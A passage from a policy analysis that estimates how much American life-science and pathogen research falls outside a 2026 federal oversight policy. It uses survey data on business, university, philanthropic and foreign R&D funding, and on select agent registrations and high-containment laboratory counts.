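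Industry totals still limit how much R&D can be both AI and biotechnology. Within any industry, the overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. For drug companies, the limit is their $218 million of AI R&D. For companies that sell scientific R&D services, it is the $2.7 billion they spent on AI, since they spent $17.5 billion on biotechnology. Adding up the limits for each industry that the National Science Board lists, with the remaining industries grouped together, gives a ceiling of about $9 billion. The minimum is zero because no industry's AI and biotechnology totals add up to more than its total R&D.

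Based on what companies reported, biological AI work therefore made up at most 8 percent of business biotechnology R&D in 2022 and at most a quarter of business AI R&D. These upper limits are too loose to show much about biological AI models, and the data don't include later investment in AI-driven biology. More than half of the AI total also comes from imputation and reweighting.

Researchers with approved projects can use the survey's confidential company records at secure federal data centers. They could narrow the range by identifying which companies reported both kinds of R&D. They could not determine the amount from these records, because companies report totals and do not describe individual projects.

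### Money from foreign companies

Foreign companies paid for about $26 billion of business R&D in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. About $9 billion of that went to drug companies, more than to any other industry. This $9 billion paid for some 7 percent of the R&D that drug companies performed in the country and made up roughly three-quarters of their outside funding.

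Most foreign funding comes from a parent company. Across all industries, foreign parents provided $22.6 billion and unaffiliated foreign companies $2.9 billion. NCSES asks a foreign-owned company to report only for its American subsidiary and to treat its owner as an outside party. Money that a Swiss drug company sends to its laboratory in New Jersey therefore counts as foreign funding, while money the American subsidiary spends on the same work from its own sales counts as company funding.

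The $9 billion therefore understates how much drug research takes place in foreign-owned laboratories. It also leaves out money that American companies receive from their subsidiaries abroad, which the survey counts as the companies' own funds. This money totaled $34.1 billion across all industries in 2023.

Oversight depends less on the owner's nationality than on whether the institution running the American laboratory receives federal life-science money. A foreign-owned vaccine company with a federal research contract can therefore have more duties than an American-owned competitor without one.

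### How much of the spending is research

A major objection to measuring the oversight gap with these dollars is that most business R&D is development, such as late-stage clinical trials, which has little bearing on pathogen risk. The survey separates basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a specific commercial use in mind, from applied research, which aims at a specific problem or commercial goal. Development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes.

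In 2023, companies across all industries spent 6 percent of their R&D money on basic research, 15 percent on applied research and 79 percent on development. If biotechnology followed the same pattern, 21 percent of the $117.1 billion, or about $25 billion, went to basic and applied research.

Drug companies do considerably more research than average. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company* divides the $114.2 billion they spent on their own R&D in 2023 into $14.6 billion of basic research, $28.4 billion of applied research and $71.3 billion of development. They also performed $11.8 billion of R&D that others paid for, including $4.1 billion of basic and applied research, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. Research made up 37 percent of all the R&D they performed.

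Companies that specialize in biotechnology research services had a lower share, despite their name. Only 25 percent of their R&D in 2023 was basic or applied research. Applying the 2023 percentages to the 2022 biotechnology total produces these estimates:

| Assumption about the research share | Estimated biotechnology research, 2022 |
|---|---|
| 21% everywhere, as in business overall | $25 billion |
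| 37% everywhere, as in drug companies | $44 billion |
| 37% for drug companies, 25% for scientific R&D services, 21% for all others | $40 billion |

The last estimate is the most plausible because it uses the rates of the companies that do the work. It assumes that research makes up the same share of biotechnology R&D as of a drug company's other R&D, which can't be checked against the published tables. Under this estimate, about two-thirds of the biotechnology total would still be development.

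Removing development also changes the comparison with universities, which devote about 90 percent of their R&D spending to basic and applied research. If drug companies and universities each spent $100 million on R&D, the companies would account for half of the total but, at these percentages, only 29 percent of the research. A share based on all R&D therefore exaggerates companies' role in the kind of laboratory work that usually concerns biosecurity experts.

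Excluding development removes the most obviously irrelevant spending, but it doesn't isolate the spending that matters for oversight. Some development involves live pathogens, such as producing a weakened virus for a vaccine. Antiviral developers also grow viruses in the presence of a candidate drug to learn how resistance might arise, and a company could reasonably report that work as either applied research or development. The July 2026 policy does not exempt an experiment because its purpose is commercial. Most of the estimated $40 billion of research, meanwhile, probably has nothing to do with pathogens.

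Small companies also devote a larger share of their R&D to basic and applied research. In 2023, such research made up about 30 percent of the R&D that companies with 10 to 249 employees paid for and performed, compared with 13 percent at companies with at least 25,000. These figures cover all industries, so the difference may be smaller or larger in biotechnology. Even so, they are another reason not to dismiss small companies for their small budgets.

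### Companies that take federal life-science money

In 2022, federal money paid for $703 million of drug companies' $116.1 billion in R&D, or 0.6 percent. The rest had no federal funding, but some of it was spent at companies that also received federal life-science money, where it would count as partly covered.

Companies can receive federal money in several ways. Federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for grants and contracts to small businesses. BARDA pays companies to develop products, and NIH contracts with companies to do research.

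No published count appears to cover all the companies that receive federal life-science money. The best partial count covers very small companies and comes from NCSES's Annual Business Survey. NCSES sent the survey for 2023 to a sample of 330,000 businesses. That year, 313 companies with one to nine employees in biotechnology research services performed federally funded R&D, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D performed by the company and funded by the federal government*. NCSES's *Domestic R&D performed by the company, by selected industry and company size* puts the total number of companies of that size in the industry at 1,190, so about 26 percent had federal research money.

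Federal agencies paid for $122 million, or 14 percent, of the $883 million that these 1,190 companies spent on R&D. The companies themselves paid for $650 million and foreign owners for another $55 million, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D performed by the company, by selected industry*.

According to the BERD Survey, about 660 of the 3,040 companies with at least ten employees and biotechnology R&D in 2022 performed some of that R&D with outside money. Outside funders include other companies and foreign parents as well as the federal government, so at most about 22 percent of the companies performed federally funded biotechnology R&D that year. The 660 may also leave out companies with federal awards for other life-science work, such as research on a conventional chemical drug.

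A few contracts with the largest companies could change the national share of biotechnology R&D that is covered more than hundreds of small grants could. About 30 of the 70 companies with at least 10,000 employees had outside money for biotechnology. If, hypothetically, companies with federal life-science awards performed half of the biotechnology R&D in that group of 70, almost a quarter of the national biotechnology total would be covered or partly covered because of them alone.

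NCSES asks companies only in odd-numbered years which federal agencies paid for their R&D. The 2024 questionnaire, *BRD-1 Business R&D Survey*, omitted the question. Even when NCSES asks it, an agency total shows how much money companies received, not how much other research those companies performed.

### Matching awards to companies

Public award records could fill much of this gap. USAspending, the government's database of grants and contracts, lists recipients and the agencies that pay them. NIH's RePORTER database describes research projects, and another federal database lists small-business research awards. An analyst could use these records to find companies with active life-science research awards and match them to a list of companies that perform life-science R&D.

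The match would have to use recipient identification numbers, or names and addresses where the numbers are missing. The analyst would also need to remove purchases of finished products, such as vaccine doses, because they are not research funding. Some awards reach companies through a university or another contractor, so matching only the main recipient's name would miss them. Such indirect funding through universities seems small in the survey data, since American universities provided less than $10 million of the R&D money that companies with at least ten employees received in 2023. But even a small payment could affect a company's legal status if it counts as federal life-science funding.

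Once the match is complete, the calculation uses R, a company's total life-science R&D, and F, the part that federal life-science funds pay for.

- Covered research is the sum of F for all companies.
- Partly covered research is the sum of R − F for companies with federal life-science money.
- Uncovered research is the sum of R for companies without it.

The very small biotechnology companies are a test case. If the 313 companies with federal research money are of average size and all of that money is for life sciences, they would perform about $232 million of R&D, with $122 million covered and $110 million partly covered. The other 877 companies would perform the remaining $651 million, or 74 percent of the total, without coverage. If the federally funded companies are twice the average size, the uncovered share falls to 47 percent. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed size because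 the published tables do not give the total R&D of the companies with federal money.

With only public data, it would be hard to remove that assumption for most companies. Publicly traded companies disclose their R&D spending, but many start-ups do not. The confidential BERD records contain the missing amounts. Approved researchers could propose to link those records to award records at a federal data center and publish totals that do not identify any company.

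The analyst would also have to decide what counts as one company. The BERD Survey combines businesses under common ownership, while the July 2026 policy refers to legal entities. If one subsidiary of a drug company accepts a federal contract, matching by parent company would count the whole group's research as at least partly covered, while matching by legal entity might count only the subsidiary's. For a group that spends several billion dollars a year on R&D, that choice could move more money between categories than all the federal grants to very small biotechnology companies combined.

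## Universities and institutes: philanthropic, foreign and internal money

American universities spent $66.8 billion on life-science R&D in fiscal year 2024, and the federal government paid for 55 percent of it. The other 45 percent came from the universities' own funds, state governments, companies, foundations and other donors. Almost all of that money counts as partly covered under the July 2026 policy, because the universities that spend it also take federal life-science money. Independent institutes are harder to classify. Many have federal grants too, but statisticians often find institutes through those grants, so they tend to miss laboratories that donors finance entirely.

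### Who pays for university life science

The university figures come from the Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey, NCSES's annual census of universities and colleges that grant at least a bachelor's degree and spend $150,000 or more a year on R&D. For fiscal 2024, 95.2 percent of the 925 eligible institutions responded, and NCSES's estimates for missing answers made up 0.4 percent of the total. These figures are much more reliable than those in the business survey.

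The table shows who paid for life-science research in fiscal 2024, calculated from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The last three columns give the same split for the largest fields within the life sciences.

| Source of money | Life sciences | Share | Biological and biomedical sciences | Health sciences | Agricultural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
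| Federal government | $36.6 billion | 54.7% | 60.6% | 54.4% | 35.6% |
| The university's own funds | $16.1 billion | 24.2% | 23.2% | 23.5% | 30.7% |
| Business | $4.3 billion | 6.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Nonprofit organizations | $4.1 billion | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| State and local government | $3.5 billion | 5.2% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 23.8% |
| All other sources | $2.2 billion | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

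Federal money is most prominent in the biological and biomedical sciences, which include most basic laboratory work on microbes. It is much less prominent in agriculture, which the 2026 policy is also meant to protect and where state governments pay for almost a quarter of the research.

For most universities, fiscal 2024 ended on June 30, 2024, before the disruption of federal grants in 2025. NCSES released the fiscal 2025 survey in late November 2026. It covers the year to June 2025, so it includes only the first few months of that disruption.

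### Ten years of small changes

Funders' shares of university research barely changed in the decade before the cuts. These shares, calculated from NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), cover research in all fields, 57 percent of it in the life sciences.

| Source of money | 2014 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 56.5% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
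| The university's own funds | 23.4% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 5.9% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Business | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| State and local government | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| All other sources | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

The federal share fell until 2018 and then recovered more than half of the loss. Nonprofit funding rose from $4.0 billion in 2014 to $6.7 billion in 2024, but its share peaked in 2018 and has since dropped below its 2014 level. Between 2023 and 2024, nonprofit funding grew by only $16 million, a decrease after adjusting for inflation.

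Universities spent 87 percent of their funding from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, on the life sciences in 2024, so HHS funding roughly indicates the trend in that field. HHS paid for 30.2 percent of all university research in both 2014 and 2024. Its funding therefore kept pace with the growth of university research as a whole, and the decade's figures give no sign of a move toward private funding.

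The universities' own contribution grew fastest, by 92 percent in ten years without adjusting for inflation, but this category is the least consistently reported. After its 2010 survey, NCSES found that some universities reported all spending from accounts set aside for research, while others reported only competitively awarded internal projects with detailed budgets. NCSES clarified the instructions in 2012. If some institutions were slow to adopt the new definition, part of the later growth came from better reporting.

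### Why the non-federal money is partly covered

A single federal life-science grant gives a university duties across all its life-science research, and large universities have hundreds of them from several agencies. The health department paid for $30.9 billion of university life science in 2024, the Department of Defense for $1.9 billion and the Department of Agriculture for $1.6 billion. A university without NIH grants may therefore fall under the policy because of a defense contract or a federally funded study of crop disease.

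The exceptions are probably small. NCSES reports that institutions that do little research are hard to identify because they often receive no federal science funding. The 244 institutions that each spent less than $1 million on research in 2023 spent a total of $164 million across all fields in 2024, and the federal government paid for $78 million of that. Even if the remaining $86 million went entirely to life science at colleges without federal life-science money, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to the uncovered share of university life science.

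The national totals don't show whether any larger universities also lack federal life-science grants, but this is very unlikely at the institutions where research is concentrated. The 30 universities that spend the most on R&D performed 42 percent of all university R&D, and 28 of them have medical schools.

An analyst could estimate the uncovered amount from public data. NCSES publishes each university's survey answers, including federal spending by field, so the analyst could add up the total life-science spending of institutions that report no federal life-science money. The result would be approximate because a new grant may create duties before the university has spent any of it.

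The 45 percent of dollars without a federal source also overstates the share of projects without one, because some of the universities' own money supports projects that also have federal sponsors. University funds include cost sharing, the part of a sponsored project that the university agrees to pay for, and overhead, such as laboratory upkeep and safety compliance, that a sponsor does not fully reimburse. *University Investments in Research Continue to Grow, According to New Data*, an Association of American Universities article by Andrews, reports that this unrecovered overhead made up more than $7 billion of the $30.2 billion that universities contributed across all fields in 2024.

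If the proportion is the same in the life sciences, about $3.7 billion of the universities' $16.1 billion went to unrecovered overhead. Some of that overhead supported federal projects, which federal oversight covers. If all of it did, the share of university life-science spending on projects without federal money would fall from 45 percent to about 40 percent.

### A foundation pays for a virology project

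Suppose a private foundation gives a university $550,000 a year to study which changes might let an animal virus infect human cells. The virus is not a select agent, and the project receives no federal money. Other biologists at the university hold NIH grants.

Because of those grants, the policy partly covers the virologist's project. The university must evaluate the project and report it if it is high-risk, but the policy does not require the government-wide review that the same experiment would need if a federal agency wanted to fund it as potential DGOF research.

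The project would appear under two sources in the HERD Survey. Suppose the foundation pays $500,000 for the research and $50,000 for overhead, but the university calculates the true overhead as $250,000 and covers the remaining $200,000 itself. The university would then report $550,000 from nonprofits and $200,000 from its own funds, although this is one project with one legal status.

The project would become covered if the virologist used an NIH grant to pay part of a technician's salary for the work. If the foundation supported the experiment at a private institute that receives no federal life-science funds, the project would not be covered. A scientist with positions at both places would be a harder case, since the policy also binds lead scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science money.

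### What counts as philanthropy

No official series measures how much donors give to American life science. The $4.1 billion in nonprofit money that universities spent in 2024 is a useful starting point, but it excludes some philanthropic money and includes money from nonprofits that are not philanthropies, such as professional associations.

NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, which is unchanged from the year before, counts foundation grants as funding from nonprofit organizations. It counts gifts that donors designate for research under "all other sources," along with money from foreign governments and other universities. The two categories total $6.3 billion, or 9.5 percent of university life-science spending.

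Endowments make it harder to separate philanthropic money from internal money. If a donor gives $100 million to endow a research center and the university spends 5 percent of the fund each year, the center receives $5 million annually, usually as the university's own money. A count of gifts would record $100 million in the first year and nothing afterward, while a count of research spending would record $5 million every year but might not identify it as philanthropy. Both counts are valid, but adding them would count the same gift twice.

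Studies that start from tax records have related problems. American private foundations list their grants on public tax returns, so an analyst can add up grants to research institutions, but this can count the same money twice. If a foundation gives $10 million to a disease charity, which keeps $2 million for administration and sends $8 million to a university, adding both grants gives $18 million, more than twice what the university received. Many grant descriptions are also too vague to classify. A grant for "general support" of a medical school might pay for research, teaching or a building, and including or excluding such grants can change the total considerably.

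Research!America's estimates of national medical research, which draw partly on tax records, put 2020 funding from foundations, health charities and state governments at about $5 billion. This is the amount left after subtracting industry, federal agencies, universities and institutes from the total. It looks low. In 2024, universities alone spent $5.9 billion from nonprofits and state and local governments on biological, biomedical and health sciences. If this spending grew at the same rate as nonprofit and state funding in all fields, it was about $4.8 billion in 2020, which would leave very little of Research!America's figure for independent institutes and hospitals. The two sources define medical research differently, but an undercount of philanthropy probably explains part of the gap.

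### Independent institutes and philanthropic laboratories

The broadest official data on nonprofits cover all fields of research. According to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), nonprofit organizations outside higher education performed $28.2 billion of R&D in 2023, up from $18.1 billion in 2010, an increase of about 15 percent after inflation. These nonprofits' share of all American R&D fell from 4.4 to 3.0 percent because business research grew much faster.

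Nonprofits also paid for $22.6 billion of R&D in 2023, including research at universities. This funding total should not be added to the total for R&D that nonprofits performed, because the two overlap. Money that an institute spends from its own endowment to run a laboratory appears in both. A foundation's support for a university laboratory appears only in the funding total, and NIH support for an independent institute appears only in the performance total.

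Universities spent about $6.7 billion from nonprofits on research in fiscal 2023, which leaves at most about $16 billion of nonprofit money for research elsewhere. Nonprofits performed $28.2 billion of R&D, so by this rough comparison, other funders, such as federal agencies and companies, must have paid for at least $12 billion of it.

The $16 billion is also a high upper limit on what donors and endowments paid for in nonprofit laboratories. It equals about a quarter of university life-science spending, but it includes physics, engineering and social science. It also includes research at institutes with federal life-science grants, where federal oversight partly covers privately funded projects. The amount outside federal oversight must be lower, but the published figures do not show by how much.

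The institutes most likely to fall outside federal oversight are also the easiest to miss. Research!America's list, drawn from NIH's grant database, omits any institute that never had an NIH grant. A database of foundation grants can miss a laboratory that a wealthy donor has endowed, because the laboratory may make no grants and receive none from other foundations. Such a laboratory could do substantial biological research, including developing biological AI models, without appearing in either source.

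The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the largest private funders of American biology, employs many scientists whose laboratories are at universities. Whether their research is attributed to the institute or the university depends on whether it is counted by employer or by location. The policy's duties depend on which institution conducts the work, and in these cases that may be both, because the institute employs the scientist while the university provides the building, safety office and students.

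To get better data, researchers could list laboratories from biosafety registrations, publications or the tax returns of research organizations, and then match the list to federal awards. Any method that starts with recipients of federal money will find few institutes that receive none.

### Money from abroad

NCSES's tables of spending by field do not list foreign money separately. Under the HERD definitions, a grant from a foreign foundation, such as Britain's Wellcome Trust, counts as nonprofit money, and a contract with a foreign drug company counts as business money. Funds from foreign governments and universities count under "all other sources". NCSES separately asks universities for their total spending from foreign sources, but that total covers all fields combined.

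Foreign governments and universities paid for at most $2.2 billion of university life science in 2024, or 3.3 percent, because their money falls in the "other" category of the field tables, which totals that amount. The real amount must be smaller, since the category also contains domestic gifts and transfers between American universities. For foreign foundations and companies, the limits are the full nonprofit and business totals, which are too high to be informative.

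Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report gifts and contracts from a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a year. These reports cover tuition agreements, buildings and scholarships as well as research, and a contract can last for years, so the reported total is a poor measure of annual laboratory spending. The law applies to higher education, so an independent institute can accept a foreign grant without filing an equivalent report. Foreign foundations generally do not file American foundation tax returns, so their grants are usually missing from those records too.

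For a project's status under the policy, a foreign foundation's money counts the same as an American foundation's.

### Federal grants in 2025 and 2026

NIH sends more than four-fifths of its budget to outside researchers. In February 2025 it began committing that money more slowly. From May through July, the total for the fiscal year was about 20 percent behind 2024's pace, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). NIH still committed its full budget by the end of September. A government shutdown then disrupted grants from October 1 to November 11, but NIH again committed its full budget by the end of fiscal 2026.

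The number of grants fell in 2025 and again in 2026 for every main type of award, including research projects and training. *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026) reports that the 2026 number was nearly 12 percent below its level in the year before President Trump took office. If total funding stayed the same, the average award must have grown by about 14 percent.

The amount of covered research can fall even when NIH commits its whole budget, because an agency can commit several years of a project's funding at once. This makes the award larger without giving the laboratory more to spend each year. Suppose that NIH has $2.5 million for projects that each cost $500,000 a year for five years. It can pay for one year of five projects, or for all five years of one. The budget records would show $2.5 million either way, but the second choice would support one laboratory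 that year instead of five.

Universities' own accounts show the effect on spending more directly, although the experience varies widely:

- Harvard's federal research revenue fell by nearly 20 percent in fiscal 2026, to $506 million, according to Nidever (2026), in *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026*, which reprints an article from the Harvard Crimson. The government had frozen $2.2 billion of the university's multi-year grants in 2025.
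- At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, terminations and stop-work orders affected 145 federal grants in early 2025, and appeals or lawsuits restored about a third. Research spending still rose by $13 million in fiscal 2025, or less than 1 percent, according to UW–Madison News' *UW–Madison ranked 7th among all American research universities* (2026). Federal money paid for 47 percent of the total.
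- Penn State (2026) reported growth of just over 2 percent in fiscal 2026, after 8 percent the year before. Spending rose by $32.2 million overall and by $48.2 million at a laboratory that the Department of Defense largely funds, so it fell by $16 million in the rest of the university.
- Virginia Commonwealth University's research spending grew by 9 percent in fiscal 2025, according to VCU News' *VCU climbs to No. 42 among public universities in record year*.

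These totals cover all fields, and the Penn State figures show that new defense money can keep a university's federal total steady while its biology grants decline. The Wisconsin and Virginia Commonwealth totals are also early, covering a year that ended in June 2025, when many universities were still spending grants they had won earlier. Harvard's report covers the following year, but the government singled out Harvard for unusually severe action, so its losses don't represent the country's.

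### Less work under the rules, or less work

A lower federal share could mean that projects have continued on private money and are now partly covered, or that they have ended. Telling which happened requires dollar amounts. The table applies a hypothetical 10 percent cut in federal money to the 2024 life-science figures, treating federal dollars as covered and all others as partly covered.

| Scenario | Covered | Partly covered | Total | Federal share |
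|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending, 2024 | $36.6 billion | $30.2 billion | $66.8 billion | 54.7% |
| Federal cut, and the projects end | $32.9 billion | $30.2 billion | $63.2 billion | 52.1% |
| Federal cut, and other funders replace all the money | $32.9 billion | $33.9 billion | $66.8 billion | 49.3% |

In the second scenario, the non-federal share grows by more than two points without a single new privately funded project.

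Other funders look unlikely to fully replace lost federal money. A 10 percent federal cut would remove $3.7 billion. To make up for it alone, nonprofits would need to increase their support for university life science by almost 90 percent, or companies would need to increase theirs by about 85 percent. Universities spend more of their own money on research than either group does, but some of it pays for cost sharing and overhead on federal projects and may end when those projects do.

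Harvard's accounts are also evidence that research shrinks when federal funding falls. Non-federal sponsors did not replace the lost federal money. Their support fell from $345 million to $333 million, while the university's own contribution stayed near $400 million. Total research activity dropped from $1.4 billion to $1.2 billion. The federal share of outside support fell from about 65 to 60 percent because federal funding declined faster than the rest.

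*New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025. The total number of graduate students fell from roughly 818,100 to 796,300. The number of master's students fell by more than the total did, dropping 5 percent to 481,200, which implies that the number of doctoral students rose slightly. Because doctoral students do much more of the laboratory work, the fall in total enrollment is only weak evidence that the research workforce has shrunk. The smaller entering class could still reduce that workforce over the next several years.

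Universities are probably replacing some lost federal funding with other money. Wisconsin is trying to attract more kinds of funders and make it easier for companies to work with its researchers, and universities commonly use internal funds to keep a laboratory open between grants. These efforts would preserve some projects as partly covered research. They are more likely to save work that a company or foundation already wants, such as drug development, than basic research with no obvious sponsor.

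Scientists who lose grants might also move to companies or private institutes without federal life-science money. Their research would fall outside federal oversight, and the HERD Survey would record only the university's loss. None of the university accounts shows how often this happens.

A cut in federal funding changes a university's own oversight duties much less than its budget. Harvard still received $506 million in federal research revenue after its cut, so its duties almost certainly remain. If a university lost its last federal life-science grant, all its remaining life-science projects would go from partly covered to uncovered, even those whose funding had not changed.

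## Pathogen research: laboratories, registrations and publications

Companies hold 17 percent of the registrations for the pathogens and toxins that the federal government regulates most tightly. Their share of all pathogen research may be somewhat larger, since one consulting firm estimated that the private sector performs about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Nonfederal sources provide a far larger share of medical research spending, three-quarters, but much of that money pays for work that involves no pathogens, such as cancer trials. Both company figures are based on who owns the laboratory, so neither separates companies that accept federal life-science money from those that don't.

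### Who registers to hold select agents

At the end of 2024, 230 entities of five types were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run together.

The table, calculated from the program's annual report, also shows how many of each type may work at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3). Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and BSL-3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease. The last column shows the number of approvals for individuals to handle the agents.

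| Type of entity | Registered entities | Approved for BSL-3 work | Access approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 (36%) | 69 (38%) | 3,517 (38%) |
| State or local government | 66 (29%) | 65 (36%) | 972 (11%) |
| Commercial | 39 (17%) | 16 (9%) | 1,221 (13%) |
| Federal government | 31 (13%) | 20 (11%) | 2,763 (30%) |
| Private nonprofit | 12 (5%) | 11 (6%) | 752 (8%) |
| Total | 230 | 181 | 9,225 |

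Companies make up 17 percent of registered entities but 9 percent of those approved for BSL-3 work. Excluding government bodies, which include state laboratories that test samples for disease, raises companies' share of registered entities to 29 percent.

Companies also tend to work at lower levels of containment. Only 16 of the 39 are approved to work at BSL-3, compared with 69 of the 82 academic institutions. The eight entities approved for BSL-4, the highest level, are all federal, academic or nonprofit. Some companies probably hold toxins, which often need less containment than live microbes. Entities on CDC's side of the program transfer botulinum neurotoxin, which has medical uses, more often than any other agent.

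The number of registered entities fell from 291 in 2015 to 247 in 2019 and 230 in 2024, a decline of 21 percent in nine years. The program reports that each type of entity has made up about the same share of the total since 2015, which implies that the number of companies fell from roughly 50 to 39. Approved transfers of agents between entities halved over the same period, from 463 to 231. Two of the three entities that withdrew in 2024 were companies, and all three said they no longer needed to work with the agents.

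The number of people approved for access shows a different trend from the number of registered companies. Companies had 8 percent of the access approvals on CDC's side of the program in 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), and 13 percent of all approvals in 2024. The 2008 figure leaves out the Agriculture Department's approvals, so the true increase may be smaller or larger. But companies' part in this work may not have shrunk as much as the number of registered companies suggests.

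Companies' biotechnology R&D nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022 without bringing more registrations. Much of the new money probably went to work that involved no dangerous pathogens or only unlisted ones. The program's requirements may also discourage research. *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024), Senate testimony by a former head of science policy at NIH, describes the security controls as strict enough to be a significant barrier. A scientist who can answer the same question with an unlisted relative of a listed virus has good reason to do so, so fewer registrations don't necessarily mean less pathogen research.

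### Why a commercial registrant may have federal money

The program defines a commercial entity as a privately owned, for-profit company, so a company with a large federal contract is in the same category as one funded by sales or investors. Applicants must describe their facilities, the agents they want, the people who will have access and the work they plan. The annual report does not list funding.

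Registered companies are probably more likely than other biotechnology companies to have federal money. Many of the listed agents cause few natural infections in the United States, so the market for a treatment or vaccine is small unless the government pays for it. The government regulates these agents largely because someone might use them as weapons. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, federal biodefense programs spent about $1 billion a year on new research, according to GAO.

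The annual report's count of 39 commercial entities does not separate companies whose research is covered by the July 2026 policy from those whose research is not. For example, it would include a hypothetical company that develops an anthrax treatment under a contract with BARDA, the federal agency that pays for emergency vaccines and treatments. The policy would cover that project and partly cover the company's other life-science projects. The count would also include a company that studies botulinum toxin with its own revenue and has no federal life-science funds, so the policy would not cover its research.

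Even the second company is subject to some federal oversight, since inspectors can visit its laboratory and its staff must pass security checks. The registration count therefore measures private involvement in the most heavily regulated research, and 17 percent is not the share of work that is invisible to the government.

The program could find out how many registrants lack federal funding by matching the names and locations in its secure national database with federal award records. It could then publish the total for each type of entity without identifying any laboratory.

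### What the list leaves out

A list of agents can't stay current with every pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The list in force at the end of 2024 omitted ordinary SARS-CoV-2 and the viruses that cause MERS, dengue and AIDS. GAO noted that it also omitted West Nile virus and hantaviruses, although federal guidance recommends BSL-3 practices for them. The list includes avian influenza virus and the reconstructed 1918 strain, but not seasonal influenza viruses.

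The omissions follow from the program's purpose. Wolinetz explains that Congress created it after the anthrax attacks to keep dangerous materials away from people who would misuse them. A virus can pose a serious risk to global health without being a likely weapon. Adding every such virus would bring more privately funded laboratories under the program, but it would also impose security rules on much ordinary medical research.

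Some work with listed species also takes place without registration. A laboratory can ask the program to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent form of a toxin, and the program publishes the exclusions it grants so that others can use them. Unregistered hospital and diagnostic laboratories may also find a listed agent in a sample. They must report it, and then either register, destroy the sample or send it to a registered entity. Unregistered laboratories made about a quarter of the 1,484 reports of this kind in 2024. Most of that work is diagnosis rather than research, so omitting it from the registry has little effect on the share of research outside federal rules.

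Revisions to the list can change the count even when no laboratory changes its work. A new version took effect on January 16, 2025, so the 2025 figures will cover a different set of agents. A company that works only with an agent removed from the list can give up its registration and continue the same experiments.

### High-containment laboratories

Counting laboratories by containment level would not depend on a list of agents. However, no one has a reliable national total of high-containment laboratories (BSL-3 and BSL-4), mainly because no law requires every such laboratory to identify itself.

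All 12 federal agencies that GAO asked said they were not responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories and did not know how many there were. Laboratories without federal funding matter most for estimating uncovered research, but GAO reported in 2007 that the government knew much less about them than about federally funded ones. The missing information included where they were, what they did and who owned them.

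Officials had more confidence in their count of BSL-4 laboratories. These cost so much to build that CDC thought an owner would be unlikely to build one without planning to use a select agent, which requires registration. But a laboratory that used only harmless substitutes would not have to register, so it would not appear in the count. Companies had no registered BSL-4 laboratories in any year from 2004 to 2009, or in 2024.

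BSL-3 laboratories are harder to count. In 2007, GAO surveyed biosafety officers and other knowledgeable people it had found through public sources. Several said that their institutions had high-containment laboratories but had not registered because they had no select agents. The survey confirms that unregistered laboratories exist, but it can't support a national estimate because the respondents were not a random sample.

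GAO therefore relied on laboratories in the select agent program. CDC's side of the program had these BSL-3 laboratories:

| Sector | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 120 | 474 |
| Federal government | 130 | 395 |
| State or local government | 118 | 295 |
| Private nonprofit | 28 | 125 |
| Commercial | 19 | 73 |
| Total | 415 | 1,362 |

The number of company laboratories nearly quadrupled, but their share rose only from 4.6 to 5.4 percent because the other sectors grew almost as fast. Full registration became mandatory only in November 2003, so some of the early growth may reflect existing laboratories completing their registration. Another 281 laboratories were registered with the Agriculture Department in 2008, and companies owned 26 of them.

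A follow-up, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), still found no reliable source for the national total. It used the registry again and reported an increase from 1,362 laboratories in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. The 2008 figure matches the CDC total in the earlier report, so both figures probably omit laboratories registered with the Agriculture Department. The White House science office disputed that high-containment laboratories had expanded at all. GAO answered that the registry gave an incomplete picture but was the most credible source available.

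The registry's more recent figures show a decline, from about 280 registered entities with BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, counting both sides of the program, to 181 in 2024. These figures count organizations, which may each have one laboratory or dozens. They also don't distinguish companies that closed their laboratories from those that kept them open for work with unlisted microbes.

Even a complete census would need a definition of a laboratory. One organization may count a single room as a laboratory, while another counts a suite of rooms as one. The biosafety level describes practices and equipment for particular work, so it can change from day to day in the same room. Some owners build to the BSL-3 standard in case they need it later but operate at BSL-2. GAO thought floor area would be a more meaningful measure, at least for BSL-4, but the data are often unavailable.

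GAO reported that in 2009 a new high-containment laboratory in the United Kingdom had to notify the national regulator and obtain consent or a license before it began work with genetically modified human pathogens or with animal pathogens. A similar US rule would also produce a count of these laboratories. To measure the share outside funding-linked oversight, the regulator would need to ask whether each institution received federal life-science money.

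### What biosafety committees reveal about companies

The NIH Guidelines require institutions that receive NIH support for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA to have an institutional biosafety committee review such work, and to register the committee with NIH. Registration may therefore be a sign that a company follows federal safety guidance.

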